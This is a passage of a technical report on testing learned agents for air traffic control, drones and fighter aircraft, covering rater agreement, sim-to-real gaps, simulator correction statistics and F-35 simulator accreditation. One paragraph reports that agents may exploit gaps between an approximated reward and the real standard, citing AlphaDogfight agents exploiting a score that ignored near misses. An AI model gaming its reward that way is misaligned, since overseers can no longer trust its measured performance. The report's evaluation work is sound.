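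Kendall's W measures the agreement of the whole group at once. For each performance, one adds up the ranks it received from all m instructors. If they agree, some totals are very high and others very low, whereas disagreement pulls the totals towards the average. With S as the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

W runs from 0 to 1, and the instructors' value was 0.64. This does not add much to the first result, because without ties the two measures are linked by

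average ρ = (mW − 1) / (m − 1).

For seven instructors, a W of 0.64 implies an average ρ of 0.58. W makes agreement look stronger than it is, since seven instructors who ranked at random would still have an average W of about 0.14.

The team shuffled the instructors' scores many times, and the real scores agreed far more closely than any shuffled set did. The instructors were therefore responding to real differences between performances. Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong, but values between 0.5 and 0.75 on a related measure are only "moderate" by the convention used in *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018).

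Moderate agreement is enough for a panel but uncomfortable for a single examiner. If 0.59 is the reliability of one instructor's grades, the reliability of an average over seven is

7 × 0.59 / (1 + 6 × 0.59) = 0.91.

In the exam, one instructor watches each session instead of seven, and the assessor works from the reports. The assessor can discount a poorly argued report but has no second opinion on what happened in that session.

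Rank measures also ignore how severely each instructor grades. If one instructor marks every performance one grade lower than another does, their rankings are identical and ρ is 1, yet they might disagree about who should pass. The team also calculated measures that account for severity and says the results were similar, so this was probably not a serious problem.

A bigger worry is that an overall figure can hide disagreement about safety. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the responses of mental-health AI. The reliability of a single expert was only 0.27, and the experts disagreed most on the highest-stakes items. Controllers have a shared curriculum and a written standard for safety, which probably explains why their ratings were much more reliable. But Carvell and colleagues do not give a separate coefficient for safety.

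Instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded people, so they can evidently apply the college's standards to software without confusion or disagreement. This removes one objection to the exam, but a given grade may not predict the same future behaviour in an agent as in a person.

### Test pilots and the Cooper–Harper scale

Aviation has a much older system for turning expert opinion into numbers. *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Cooper and Harper, 1969) set out a scale from 1 to 10 on which test pilots rate how an aircraft handles. The pilot flies a defined task and then answers up to three questions: whether the aircraft is controllable, whether the pilot can achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload, and whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. An aircraft that passes all three gets a rating from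 1 to 3. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean its deficiencies warrant improvement, ratings from 7 to 9 mean they require improvement, and a 10 means the pilot would lose control.

The rating system is meant to limit the pilot's discretion. According to Rotor & Wing's *Flight-Test Icon Takes Last Flight*, trained test pilots use defined terms to judge how hard they must work to perform a defined task to a defined standard. The Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Handling Qualities* adds that tasks should be repeatable and require enough control inputs to stress the system.

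Pilots can still disagree, because they differ in skill and technique and interpret the scale's wording differently. For the NASA report *Fixed-Base Simulator Pilot Rating Surveys for Predicting Lateral-Directional Handling Qualities*, Taylor and Iliff collected ratings of a wide range of simplified aircraft in a simple simulator, to predict both the ratings and how much they vary. If, for example, pilots' ratings of one aircraft followed a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about one pilot in six would rate it 3 or better and call it satisfactory, while another one in six would rate it 7 or worse and require changes. Reducing the standard deviation of their average rating to half a point would take nine independent pilots.

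People who watch a performance also differ in how they rate it. In the first study in *Understanding Variance in Pilot Performance Ratings*, 92 airline pilots used a standard form to grade films of crews in a simulator. The ratings varied considerably between flight examiners, captains and first officers. This task is closer to what the NATS instructors did, and the result suggests that they agreed partly because they were all college instructors. Working controllers might have agreed less.

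The same rater can also grade the same performance differently on different occasions. In the simulated ship landings of *Inter- and Intra- Pilot Rating Variability during Dynamic Interface Simulations* (2023), some runs repeated earlier wind conditions, so researchers can compare a pilot's ratings of the same task. Carvell and colleagues report no such test of whether an instructor would grade a session the same way twice. The test would be easy to add, since BluebirdDT can replay any session.

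The Cooper–Harper scale rates the pilot's effort, so it does not transfer to a learned controller that flies the aircraft. Evaluations of such a controller can still use a published scale, a fixed set of tasks and a measure of how far other pilots would agree. The AlphaDogfight and X-62A pilots gave opinions on agents without any of these.

### Whether a human exam is valid for a machine

An exam can leave out any ability that every candidate has. The college does not need to test whether a trainee would wonder about a pilot who sounds confused, doubt an impossible radar reading or call for help when overwhelmed, because almost any adult would. An agent might separate aircraft just as well in the exam and do none of these things, so the same grade would justify less confidence in the agent than in the trainee.

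The machine version of the exam widens this gap. Carvell and colleagues list 39 behaviours that it covers, three that it partly covers and 22 that it leaves out. An agent does not have to check that a pilot has repeated an instruction correctly, manage an aircraft without a transponder or resolve a conflict by negotiating with a neighbouring controller. The organisers can also switch off the wind if an agent cannot handle it. These omissions are sensible in a first test of the core task, but they mean a machine's pass would not be equivalent to a person's.

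Even for a person, a pass only gives admission to advanced training. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, observed two UK operations rooms and interviewed controllers about what comes later. Controllers must qualify separately for each sector and work at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified. Their colleagues also keep adjusting how much they trust them. A controller may use shortcuts and leave things unsaid with a familiar colleague, but is more formal and cautious with someone newly qualified. The human exam is one part of this system, and NATS does not need it to predict a trainee's whole career.

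The exam's test of separation transfers fully to agents, because two aircraft that will stay 1,000 feet apart without further instructions are separated whether a person or a program arranged it. When an instructor finds that an agent failed to ensure this, the finding is as valid as it would be for a human. A pass also involves a prediction that the candidate will do equally well in traffic that the exam did not include, and instructors base that prediction on their experience with people. The safety failures of Hawk and Falcon are therefore better evidence than a pass would have been.

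Hawk's developers can at least read its rules and work out where else they would fail, but they could not do this with a neural network. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study based on Project Bluebird, describes a hypothetical learned agent that has passed Machine Basic Training and advises a controller who handles live traffic. A supervisor can ask a human trainee "why did you do that?" and learn whether a good decision came from good reasoning. The case study raises the questions of what would count as an explanation from a learned agent and whether the exam needs to change for agents whose reasoning nobody can inspect, but it answers neither.

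Carvell and colleagues can fairly reply to much of this that they offer the exam as a measure of progress. Academic studies often simplify air traffic control to suit the algorithm, whereas the exam tests agents against a standard that working controllers recognise. They leave human factors to future work and do not propose to license an agent that passes, so the objection is decisive only against someone who would license an agent for passing.

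The developers plan to turn the instructors' feedback into reward functions, so that learned agents can train on an approximation of what instructors want. This should produce better agents, but they may learn to exploit the differences between the approximation and the real standard, much as the AlphaDogfight agents exploited a score that ignored near misses. The developers also plan to have experts check the resulting behaviour, which is the right safeguard if the experts look for new faults as well as those the reward already covers.

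### What working controllers thought of the agents

In a later study, controllers watched Hawk and Falcon manage a simulated sector and commented aloud. The display marked which other aircraft each agent was taking into account and showed Falcon's plans. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling.

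Some of the controllers' complaints were that Hawk was too cautious. It treated one aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it at 12 knots, which closes the gap by only one nautical mile every five minutes. It also kept a flight on assigned headings when, in their view, the flight could have returned to its own route. The exam assessor, however, had found Hawk not cautious enough. Both criticisms could be correct, since an agent that judges risk poorly can treat a harmless aircraft as a risk and overlook a dangerous one.

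Procter and colleagues also found that an agent can behave safely and understandably and still lose controllers' trust if it does not work the way they would. An expert may therefore disapprove of an agent's style even when the agent is safe. This is a good reason to prefer the exam's written reports to its grades, since a reader can tell from a report whether the instructor objected to a hazard or to an unfamiliar technique.

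The project's next planned step was a trial with live traffic data in 2026. According to Aerospace America, an agent would receive the same information as the controllers on duty and send its instructions to simulated copies of the aircraft. Researchers would compare its performance with the controllers'. The partners do not appear to have published a result. Such a trial would test an agent on traffic that no instructor had designed, without risk to real flights. But once the agent gives an instruction that the human controller did not, the simulated aircraft leaves the real one's path, and the simulator alone determines whether the instruction turns out to be safe.

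## Small drones trained in simulation: what changed in flight

Small drones offer the most detailed public record of the sim-to-real gap. They can crash without hurting anyone, so researchers can test unproven agents on them, whereas nobody would let such an agent direct real airliners. University teams also publish what went wrong, including details that the official accounts of the X-62A omit.

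### The interceptor's first flights

The fixed-wing interceptor that van Hamersveld and colleagues trained in simulation did badly in its first flights against another drone. The team couldn't tell whether the learned controller behaved differently in real air or the vision software was losing the target. To find out, they replaced the camera's detections with a virtual target. A program took the interceptor's measured position and orientation, worked out where a drone 1.7 metres wide would appear in the image, and passed that outline to the rest of the system. Any remaining failure had to come from something other than the vision software.

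One problem was that measurements arrived more slowly in flight than in training. The interceptor reached 30 metres per second in simulation. At that speed, it travels 60 centimetres between measurements if they arrive 50 times a second, but three metres if they arrive ten times a second. A pass counts as a hit if it comes within three metres of the target.

Another problem came from an input that gave the time since the engagement began. In the simulator, this number could not exceed the length of an episode. In flight, the controller ran continuously while an operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the number grew far beyond anything in training and the controller behaved unpredictably. The team removed the input. A more accurate model of the aircraft would not have prevented either problem, because neither involved aerodynamics.

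The controller then intercepted targets in all three kinds of test. The last column gives the range of true success rates compatible with each result.

| Target | Attempts | Interceptions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 | 36% to nearly 100% |
| Virtual, moving at 8 metres per second | 8 | 4 | 16% to 84% |
| Real drone, with a pilot evading | 6 | 3 | 12% to 88% |

Van Hamersveld and colleagues conclude that the controller performed comparably in flight and in simulation. The flight results are consistent with this, but they are too imprecise to test it well. In simulation, the success rate was 83% when the interceptor chased the target from behind and 47% when it approached at 45 degrees, and both figures fall well inside the flight intervals for the moving targets.

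The tests also used different definitions of success. In the simulator, a hit means coming within three metres. In five of the six flights against the stationary target, the team judged from video that the interceptor had passed through it, although in two of these the pilot had taken over just beforehand. Against the real drone, both pilots took control at the last moment to avoid a collision, and the target's flight log failed 17 seconds after launch. The team estimated the distances from still images as 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres, and notes that the aircraft came closer than the images show. It counted all three as interceptions, but counted a pass 5.6 metres from a virtual target as a miss. This is reasonable because the pilots deliberately prevented the real collisions, but it makes the success rate against real targets depend partly on the team's judgement.

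### The unexplained rudder

The controller's habit of swinging the rudder back and forth appeared in the simulator as well as in flight, so it was not a sim-to-real gap. The team tried to find out what the habit was for:

- Swinging the nose might give the camera several viewpoints and so a better estimate of distance. But with a perfect simulated camera, which made the position estimate almost exact, the swinging continued unchanged.
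- It might widen the search for a lost target, but the controller found lost targets about equally well without it.
- It might act as an air brake, but the airspeed was about the same either way.

The team found that the oscillation grew almost in proportion to the controller's estimate of the distance to the target. When the researchers supplied a false distance, the rudder movement followed the false number. They can therefore predict the oscillation fairly well without knowing why it happens. That is useful to a certifier who cares about predictability, but it gives little reason to expect the same pattern in untested conditions.

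### After the hit

The training rewards probably explain why the interceptor turned back so violently after passing through a virtual target, a situation its training never included. The controller lost reward whenever the target was out of view, and the penalty grew over the first four seconds. After the pass, the target was behind the aircraft and out of view, and the controller had not learned to treat the task as finished.

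The team ran 62,640 simulated engagements to compare this controller with two conventional ones. Each simulation stopped at the hit, so none could have revealed the turn. The omission hardly matters for a single-use interceptor, which blows itself up when it succeeds, but it matters a great deal in a practice flight, when another aircraft is nearby and both are supposed to survive.

An evaluator can look for this kind of unseen scenario in the list of events that end a simulated episode. This simulator also stopped when the aircraft stalled, flew below ten metres or lost the target for more than four seconds. In each case the evaluator can let the simulator run on long enough to see what the aircraft does next, which would add little work to most test programmes.

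The learned controller was trained on targets that flew at no more than 12 metres per second along each axis, so fast targets were another condition outside its training. Against simulated targets flying at 20 metres per second, it succeeded 70% of the time. A conventional controller that kept the drone's nose pointed at the target succeeded 92% of the time, although it had done worse than the learned one in most other conditions. This comparison comes only from simulation, because the team did not test the conventional controllers in real flight.

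### A simulator error that the flights did not reveal

After the real flights, the team found a mistake in the training simulator's equations. The code had mixed up accelerations measured relative to the ground with those measured relative to the aircraft. This produced a false force that resisted every turn and made turning about twice as hard as it should have been.

Van Hamersveld and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, since the controller intercepted real targets despite having trained with the wrong physics. That is a fair reading, but the episode also shows that a few successful flights are weak evidence of a simulator's accuracy. The aircraft flew 20 engagements without the team noticing that the simulator had its turning wrong by a factor of two.

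The direction of the error may also have been lucky. The simulator added a false resistance to turning, so the real aircraft was more agile than the simulated one. If the error had made turning too easy, the controller might have relied on turns that the real aircraft could not make.

### How Swift used real flights to correct its simulator

Drone racing teams had already found a more systematic way to deal with such errors. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first autonomous drone to beat human champions in real races. Swift flew a 75-metre lap through seven gates using only its own camera and motion sensors.

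The team first trained a controller in an ordinary simulator, which took 50 minutes. They then flew it around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. They compared these recordings with the drone's own sensor data and with the simulator, and found two kinds of error.

The drone's estimate of its own position and speed drifted differently on each run. The team modelled this drift with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can generate many plausible patterns of drift from a few recorded ones. The simulator also predicted slightly wrong accelerations, but these errors were largely the same each time, so for each simulated moment the team found the five most similar moments in the real recordings and added their average error to the predicted acceleration. The team then continued training in the corrected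 simulator for a fifth as many steps as before.

In simulated tests with realistic noise or aerodynamics, the corrected controller, Swift, completed the track, while three alternatives without the real data could not finish a single lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not entirely fair, so they also gave the alternatives the data on drift. The alternatives improved, but only Swift finished reliably. A second round of correction made very little difference.

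Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions and set the fastest time. It lost four races by colliding with the opponent, four by hitting a gate and only two by being slower. It therefore crashed out of at least 8 of the 25 races (32%) while flying at champion level. More accurate physics in the simulator could not have prevented the collisions with opponents, because Swift could not detect other drones.

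The correction also applied only where the team had measured it. Swift's vision relied on the track looking the way it had during training, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the system can fail if the lighting changes.

### The Abu Dhabi races

Later contests were harder because teams could not measure the track as precisely. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing*, a 2025 paper by another entrant, describes the rules.

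According to that paper, each drone carries a single forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, and must fly through gates 1.5 metres wide at speeds that can exceed 100 kilometres per hour.

The Delft team won the human-against-AI event in April 2025 with MonoRace. Bahnam and colleagues report that the organisers recorded finishing times for the team's drone in the first two rounds, but none for the three champions it beat. Neither drone had a recorded time in the final. A knockout win can therefore mean that the opponent crashed, or that both drones did.

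The team's most reliable controller completed 88% of its 43 flights, and most of the failures came from hardware or development problems. The controller that won the time trial completed five of seven. In simulation, every controller succeeded about 90% of the time, but the simulator left out the causes of several real crashes:

- Hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g. It then returned wildly wrong readings, and the drone lost track of its position.
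- Under high thrust, a camera cable bent and touched other electronics, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images on ten recorded flights. Two of those flights ended in crashes.
- In a race with four drones, MonoRace flew into another team's drone because it had no way to detect one.

Bahnam and colleagues fixed the first problem by replacing the accelerometer's readings with predictions whenever the two differed too much. They report a 100% success rate after the change, but this is based on three flights, for which the zero-failure bound on the failure rate is 63%.

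A human pilot, MinChan Kim, won the next contest, in January 2026. The organisers' press release on ITWeb, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), reports that he and a drone from the Abu Dhabi team TII Racing had four wins each before the deciding race. The drone, which had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, then hit a gate and could not recover. According to Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*, Kim had flown cautiously in the early rounds and often let the drone lead, which worked in his favour when the drone began to crash.

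Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher at the institute behind TII Racing, told the newspaper that Kim could recover from a crash but her team's drone could not. She also said that unfamiliar lighting can affect the drone's camera and that turbulence from a nearby drone can make it lose control. In a race between four autonomous drones, two hit gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course and the fourth finished. Delft's team, whose drone had collided with another the year before, won the event's main multi-drone race. The organisers say the teams were more stable than in 2025, but their press release gives no crash rates.

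*Science Robotics* published the MonoRace paper in October 2026, and Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reported the 2025 victory. By then, Kim had beaten a drone from a rival team. Both results are consistent with drones that are faster than the best humans when they finish but crash too often to win reliably.

### What randomising the physics can cover

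MonoRace and the interceptor relied on domain randomisation, the method that Lockheed Martin later used for the X-62A's missile-evasion agents. Let θ be the simulator's physical parameters, such as motor strength and drag, and let J(π, θ) be the expected total reward of a policy π in a simulator with those parameters. Ordinary training maximises J(π, θ₀), where θ₀ is the designers' best estimate of θ. Domain randomisation draws a new θ for each episode and maximises the average of J(π, θ).

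Varying the simulator's parameters by up to 30% was valuable for the interceptor, because the team's measurements fitted some aerodynamic forces poorly. During MonoRace's fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds differed substantially from the simulator's standard model, sometimes beyond what a 30% variation would cover, but the drone kept flying.

Wider randomisation usually makes a controller more cautious. MonoRace's most reliable controller trained with most parameters varying by 50% and completed the course in about 23 seconds. Its fastest controller trained with less variation in several parameters and took about 16 seconds. Their rewards also differed, so randomisation explains only part of the difference in time.

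A success rate from a randomised simulator is an average over many simulated drones with different parameters, so it may not be the success rate of any one drone. MonoRace's average would be 90%, for example, if one in ten of its simulated drones always crashed and the other nine never did, but any real drone would then have a success rate of either 0% or 100%.

Random draws can also miss dangerous combinations. MonoRace's simulator varies about 30 parameters. If a crash requires three particular ones of them to be in the worst tenth of their ranges at once, only one draw in a thousand will produce it. The team evaluated each controller in 100 simulated flights, which would have had about a 10% chance of including such a case.

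The most serious limit of randomisation is that it only varies what the simulator already contains. Varying drag or motor strength, for example, will not reproduce a cable touching a circuit board. The interceptor's training included long gaps in detection, but no false detections like the one that sent it after a bird or some other aircraft. During that chase, the detector lost the object for 3.7 seconds, and the interceptor kept flying towards where it expected the object to be. Van Hamersveld and colleagues rightly see this behaviour as a strength when the target is real, but here it prolonged the mistaken chase.

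This limit also affects claims about unseen scenarios. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (Gaudet, 2026) trains a controller for a hypersonic interceptor and reports that it generalises well to engagements, flight conditions and target manoeuvres absent from training. The detailed simulator models sensor noise, delays and uncertain aerodynamics, and testing on new manoeuvres is much better than testing only on familiar ones. But the new scenarios run in the same simulator, which also gives the controller the target's exact relative velocity. They test whether the controller copes with new situations under known physics, and so omit most of the surprises that the small drones met in flight.

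### Correcting simulated results with paired flights

If a simulator's results are biased, a few real flights can measure the bias. The tester flies some scenarios for real, runs the same scenarios in the simulator and compares the outcomes. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use this estimate:

real success rate ≈ simulated mean + average of (real − simulated) over the paired tests.

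Suppose a controller succeeds in 95% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired tests, it succeeds in 80% of the real flights and 94% of the matching simulations. Its success rate is 14 percentage points lower in the real flights, so the corrected estimate for real flights is 95 − 14 = 81%.

The precision of this estimate depends on whether the simulator fails in the same scenarios as the aircraft. In the example, the aircraft fails ten times and the simulator fails three times.

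| Evidence | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 real flights alone | 80% | 69–91% |
| Paired tests, where all three simulated failures also failed in flight | 81% | 71–91% |
| Paired tests, where none of the three failed in flight | 81% | 67–95% |

Even in the favourable case, 10,000 simulated runs narrow the interval only slightly. A million would narrow it by only about another hundredth of a percentage point at each end, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 real flights. In the unfavourable case, adding simulated runs makes the estimate less precise than using the real flights alone.

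Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this loss by giving the simulator less weight when it predicts poorly. With n paired tests, k extra simulated runs and the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)),

where σ² is the variance of the real results and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results across the paired tests. With unlimited simulation, this approaches (σ²/n)(1 − ρ²). In the favourable case above, ρ is about 0.5, so 50 paired flights are worth about 67 flights without a simulator. If ρ is zero, the simulator contributes nothing, however many runs it produces.

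The gains in real experiments vary enormously:

| Task | Paired tests | Correlation | Benefit from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm picking up varied objects | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| Second arm controller, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
| Second arm controller, three easier positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Car's closest distance to another vehicle at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | 83% lower variance |
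| Walking robot's error in following speed commands | 200 | 0.07 | 0.3% lower variance |

The car's result is impressive because matching its precision without simulation would have taken 807 real events. But that simulator reconstructed recorded drives, so the positions of other vehicles came from the real world. For the walking robot, Luo and colleagues trained a second model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the speed command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but used up some of the paired tests, and the variance fell by only about 6%.

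The robot arm's results are more worrying for certification. Its simulator correctly identified one starting position as harder than the others. When Badithela and colleagues removed that position, the controller succeeded more often and the correlation disappeared. A simulator may therefore predict the obvious failures of a mediocre controller but be little help in predicting the remaining failures of a good one.

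The correlation can also depend on what is measured, even within the same simulator. For MonoRace, paired flights would probably reduce the testing needed more for speed than for safety.

The method requires the real tests to be a random sample of the simulated conditions. If a flight-test team avoids strong wind, the correction will describe the simulator's error in calm air. Van Hamersveld and colleagues could have turned their eight flights against a moving virtual target into paired tests, because they knew the target's path and the interceptor's starting positions. Eight pairs would have left a wide interval, but they would have shown whether the interceptor failed in the same engagements in simulation as in flight.

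### Why rare failures remain out of reach

Both methods estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues say that theirs does not address rare, extreme failures. Suppose a controller fails once in 10,000 real flights. Fifty real flights, each paired with a matching simulation, have only a 0.5% chance of including a failure. If every flight and simulation succeeds, all 50 differences are zero, and the usual calculation wrongly gives a correction of zero with no uncertainty.

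A sounder approach is to consider the failures that the simulator misses. Let m be the probability that a real flight fails in a scenario where the simulated one succeeds. Then

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + m.

If 50 paired flights produce no missed failure, the 95% upper bound on m is 5.8%, the same bound that 50 real flights without a failure would put on the failure rate. Showing that m is below one in a million would take about three million paired flights, as many as it would take to test the failure rate directly without a simulator. The same arithmetic applies when a military programme validates a simulator against a few live flights.

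This bound is harsh because it treats the simulator as a black box. Engineers who understand an aircraft's aerodynamics can argue that certain errors are impossible or too small to matter, and so justify a lower m for failures with aerodynamic causes. The argument is less convincing for the failures the drone teams reported, which came from a saturated sensor, a loose cable, an undetected opponent and a false target.

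Small drones can be tested directly over many flights. At 23 seconds a flight, MonoRace's most reliable controller would need about 19 hours in the air, plus time for batteries and repairs, to complete the 3,000 clean flights that would bring the bound on its failure rate down to 0.1%. That controller failed in five of its 43 flights, so it was far from ready for such a test.

Simulation can still help by identifying dangerous conditions to test on the real aircraft. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating real tests where the simulator and reality differ most. This uses scarce flights better than repeating easy ones, but the results no longer give a failure rate unless the tester also knows how often those conditions occur in operation. Simulator results or engineers' judgement must also suggest which conditions to test, whereas the Delft team learned about the accelerometer's limit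 from crashes.

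## The F-35 simulator and the Pentagon's rules for simulated evidence

Researchers can check a small drone's simulator by flying the drone, but an equivalent check for a fighter that must penetrate a modern air-defence network would require a war. The US Department of Defense faced this problem with the F-35, a stealth fighter, and had to finish the aircraft's operational testing in a simulator. The simulator was almost six years late, even though it only had to support testing with a human pilot. Testing a learned controller would place greater demands on it.

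### Why test ranges were not enough

US law prohibits full-rate production of a major weapon before operational testing, in which military crews use the weapon in realistic conditions. The office of the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these tests. As *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains, the director must report to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and successful.

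The F-35's formal tests began in December 2018. They included 89 trial missions over test ranges, according to a partly redacted report by DOT&E (2024), but the ranges had too few realistic enemies. The programme had 16 emulators of modern air-defence radars, and it moved 13 of them from Nevada to the California coast for the last four missions. F-16s and F/A-18s played the enemy in the air. The hardest defensive missions called for opponents with technology of the F-35's generation, but only one mission included such an aircraft. When there were too few aircraft, controllers sent some that had been "shot down" back into the fight, five times in one mission.

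Nobody could fire live missiles at the crewed aircraft either, so software on the range calculated each missile's path and whether it hit. In its annual report for 2020, DOT&E concluded that the F-35 could be evaluated adequately only in a simulator or in actual combat against a comparably equipped enemy.

### What the Joint Simulation Environment models

The simulator is the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. F-35 pilots sit in cockpits with the aircraft's full controls and displays, inside domes that show the outside view. A model called F-35 In-A-Box uses the aircraft's own software to reproduce how the aircraft flies and how its sensors and other mission systems behave. Other pilots fly enemy aircraft from similar cockpits with generic controls. Digital models supply the terrain, the surface-to-air missiles and the friendly support aircraft.

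The simulated F-35s never broke down, so the simulator measured how well working F-35s fight. In one group of 20 range missions with real aircraft, the testers could not field the planned formations in 13 because too few aircraft were working. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the annual report for 2023, found that on average only 30% of US F-35s could perform all their assigned missions in the year to September 2023. Leaving breakdowns out of the simulator is reasonable because the testers studied reliability separately, but a commander who plans with the simulator's results has to account for them.

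### Why it took until 2023

The programme originally needed the JSE by the end of 2017. By 2020 the buildings, cockpits and terrain were in place, but the team had not finished fitting together the models of the F-35, its enemies and their weapons. Some faults appeared only when several models interacted, and the separate teams that had to fix them could not travel during the pandemic. Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability* adds that disputes over intellectual property and software licences contributed to the delay. In August 2020 the programme office found that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35's capabilities, according to a 2021 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

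Validating the JSE also required data from real flights. DOT&E warned in its 2019 report that without this data the simulator could mislead the officials who buy the aircraft, the crews who fly it and Congress. The programme therefore could not skip the range missions to save time, even though the simulator existed because those missions were inadequate.

The F-35's executive committee accredited the JSE "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, with 65 unresolved deficiencies affecting the F-35 model, the simulated battlefield and the models of other forces. DOT&E reviewed the programme's plans for working around the deficiencies, judged that the tests would be adequate and let the tests proceed. The validation report that DOT&E cites is dated 7 September, six days after the accreditation, though the work behind it may have been finished earlier.

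A simulator with known defects can still be accredited, because a defect matters only if it could change the results for the simulator's intended use. But the public reports do not list the 65 defects, so outsiders cannot judge whether any of them could have changed the results.

### The 64 scored trials

The crews completed the scored trials on 21 September 2023, according to Military Times' *F-35 program finishes years-late tests needed for full production* (2023).

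| Mission | Scored trials |
|---|---|
| Defence against crewed aircraft | 11 |
| Defence against cruise missiles | 22 |
| Combined attack on enemy aircraft, air defences and ground targets | 31 |

The F-35 pilots were a mix of serving and contractor pilots, and most had flown in the JSE before. Sixty-four trials is a small number for any claim about reliability. Even if the F-35s had succeeded in all 11 missions against crewed aircraft, the zero-failure bound on their failure rate would be 24%.

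The trials were better suited to comparing conditions. The 31 combined missions followed a test design that varied eight factors, including the time of day, the range of the enemy's missiles and how cluttered the target area was. Each factor had two or three settings, giving 576 possible combinations. Testers do not have to try them all if each factor's effect depends little on the others. For instance, they can compare all the night missions with all the day missions and assume that darkness reduces performance by about the same amount whatever the target is.

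This assumption is plausible for trained pilots, whose ability to fly at night does not depend on whether the target is a bridge. It is less safe for a neural network, which could perform well at night and well against bridges but fail against a bridge at night. A test plan of the same size would therefore support weaker conclusions about a learned controller.

The cruise-missile trials had a more basic problem. DOT&E found that their limited scope effectively prevented testers from assessing the F-35's performance in that mission from start to finish. The range tests had the same weakness. About a third of the simulator trials therefore covered a mission that testers could only partly evaluate in the simulator.

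After each simulated mission, the pilots also rated from 1 to 6 how well the aircraft had kept them aware of friends and enemies, helped them sort targets and warned them of threats. DOT&E cautions against treating these ratings, which describe what pilots perceived, as an assessment of the F-35's performance. DOT&E kept expert opinion separate from the mission results, which the pilots who praised ALPHA and the AlphaDogfight winner had no means of doing.

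### Live tests with a simulated part

The range missions were supposed to provide the real data for checking the JSE, but they depended on simulation too. The enemy's missiles existed only in software, so another program had to imitate the warnings that the F-35's sensors would have given the pilots when a missile was coming.

The program tracked missiles perfectly, which real sensors do not, and it produced radar tracks even when the pilot had switched the radar to standby. DOT&E concludes that the simulated warnings very probably exceeded what the aircraft could provide in combat and sometimes biased the result in the F-35's favour. Nobody can measure the size of this effect, because safety rules forbid the necessary tests with live missiles.

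Range missions and simulator trials handled air-to-air missiles in similar ways, so agreement between them on how often F-35s survived missile attacks might partly reflect similar assumptions. Agreement on how the aircraft flew or what its radar detected would be stronger evidence that the simulator was accurate, because real hardware produced the range data. Live firings of the F-35's own weapons at drones and ground targets also gave the testers independent data on those weapons, but not on the missiles the F-35 must survive.

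### The production decision

DOT&E delivered its classified report in February 2024, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief approved full-rate production on 12 March. The simulator trials had removed the last legal obstacle to that decision, which the programme had awaited for years. The manufacturer had already built 628 F-35s for the US services by the time of the trials, so a bad result could have changed tactics, upgrades or the size of later orders, but not whether the United States would have an F-35 fleet.

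POGO objects that Congress had only a month to study the report, which few staff members had clearance to read. POGO also lists defects that it thinks should have blocked approval, such as an inaccurate gun and poor reliability. These were found on real aircraft, so they do not count against the simulator. The complaint about secrecy is relevant, because the redacted version, which became public in November 2024 according to Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024), omits the outcomes of the simulated battles. The public can find out how many battles were simulated, but not how many the F-35s won or how closely the simulator's results matched those from the range.

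### The rules for validating a simulator

DOT&E's memorandum *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation* (2016) was the governing document for most of this period. Its author, the director Michael Gilmore, called it "extremely dangerous" to extrapolate a model's results beyond the domain in which testers had validated it. He had seen officials accredit models after comparing live and simulated results side by side and judging them close enough. He wrote that expert review was useful but not enough by itself to validate a model adequately.

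The simulation manual discussed at the start, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), replaced the memorandum in December 2024. The department's testing manual for AI-enabled systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), took effect the same day.

| Subject | Simulators (5000.102) | AI-enabled systems (5000.101) |
|---|---|---|
| Live data | Matching live and simulated tests across as much of the operating envelope as possible | The same rules for any simulator, plus test data that developers never see |
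| Uncertainty | Estimates of both random and systematic error | Analysis that allows for training to produce different models from the same data |
| Expert opinion | A fallback where live data are missing | Experts on the test team, and tests of whether users can predict the system |
| After a change | New live data go back into the model, and a new use needs a new review | Plans must state when models are retrained and what tests follow |

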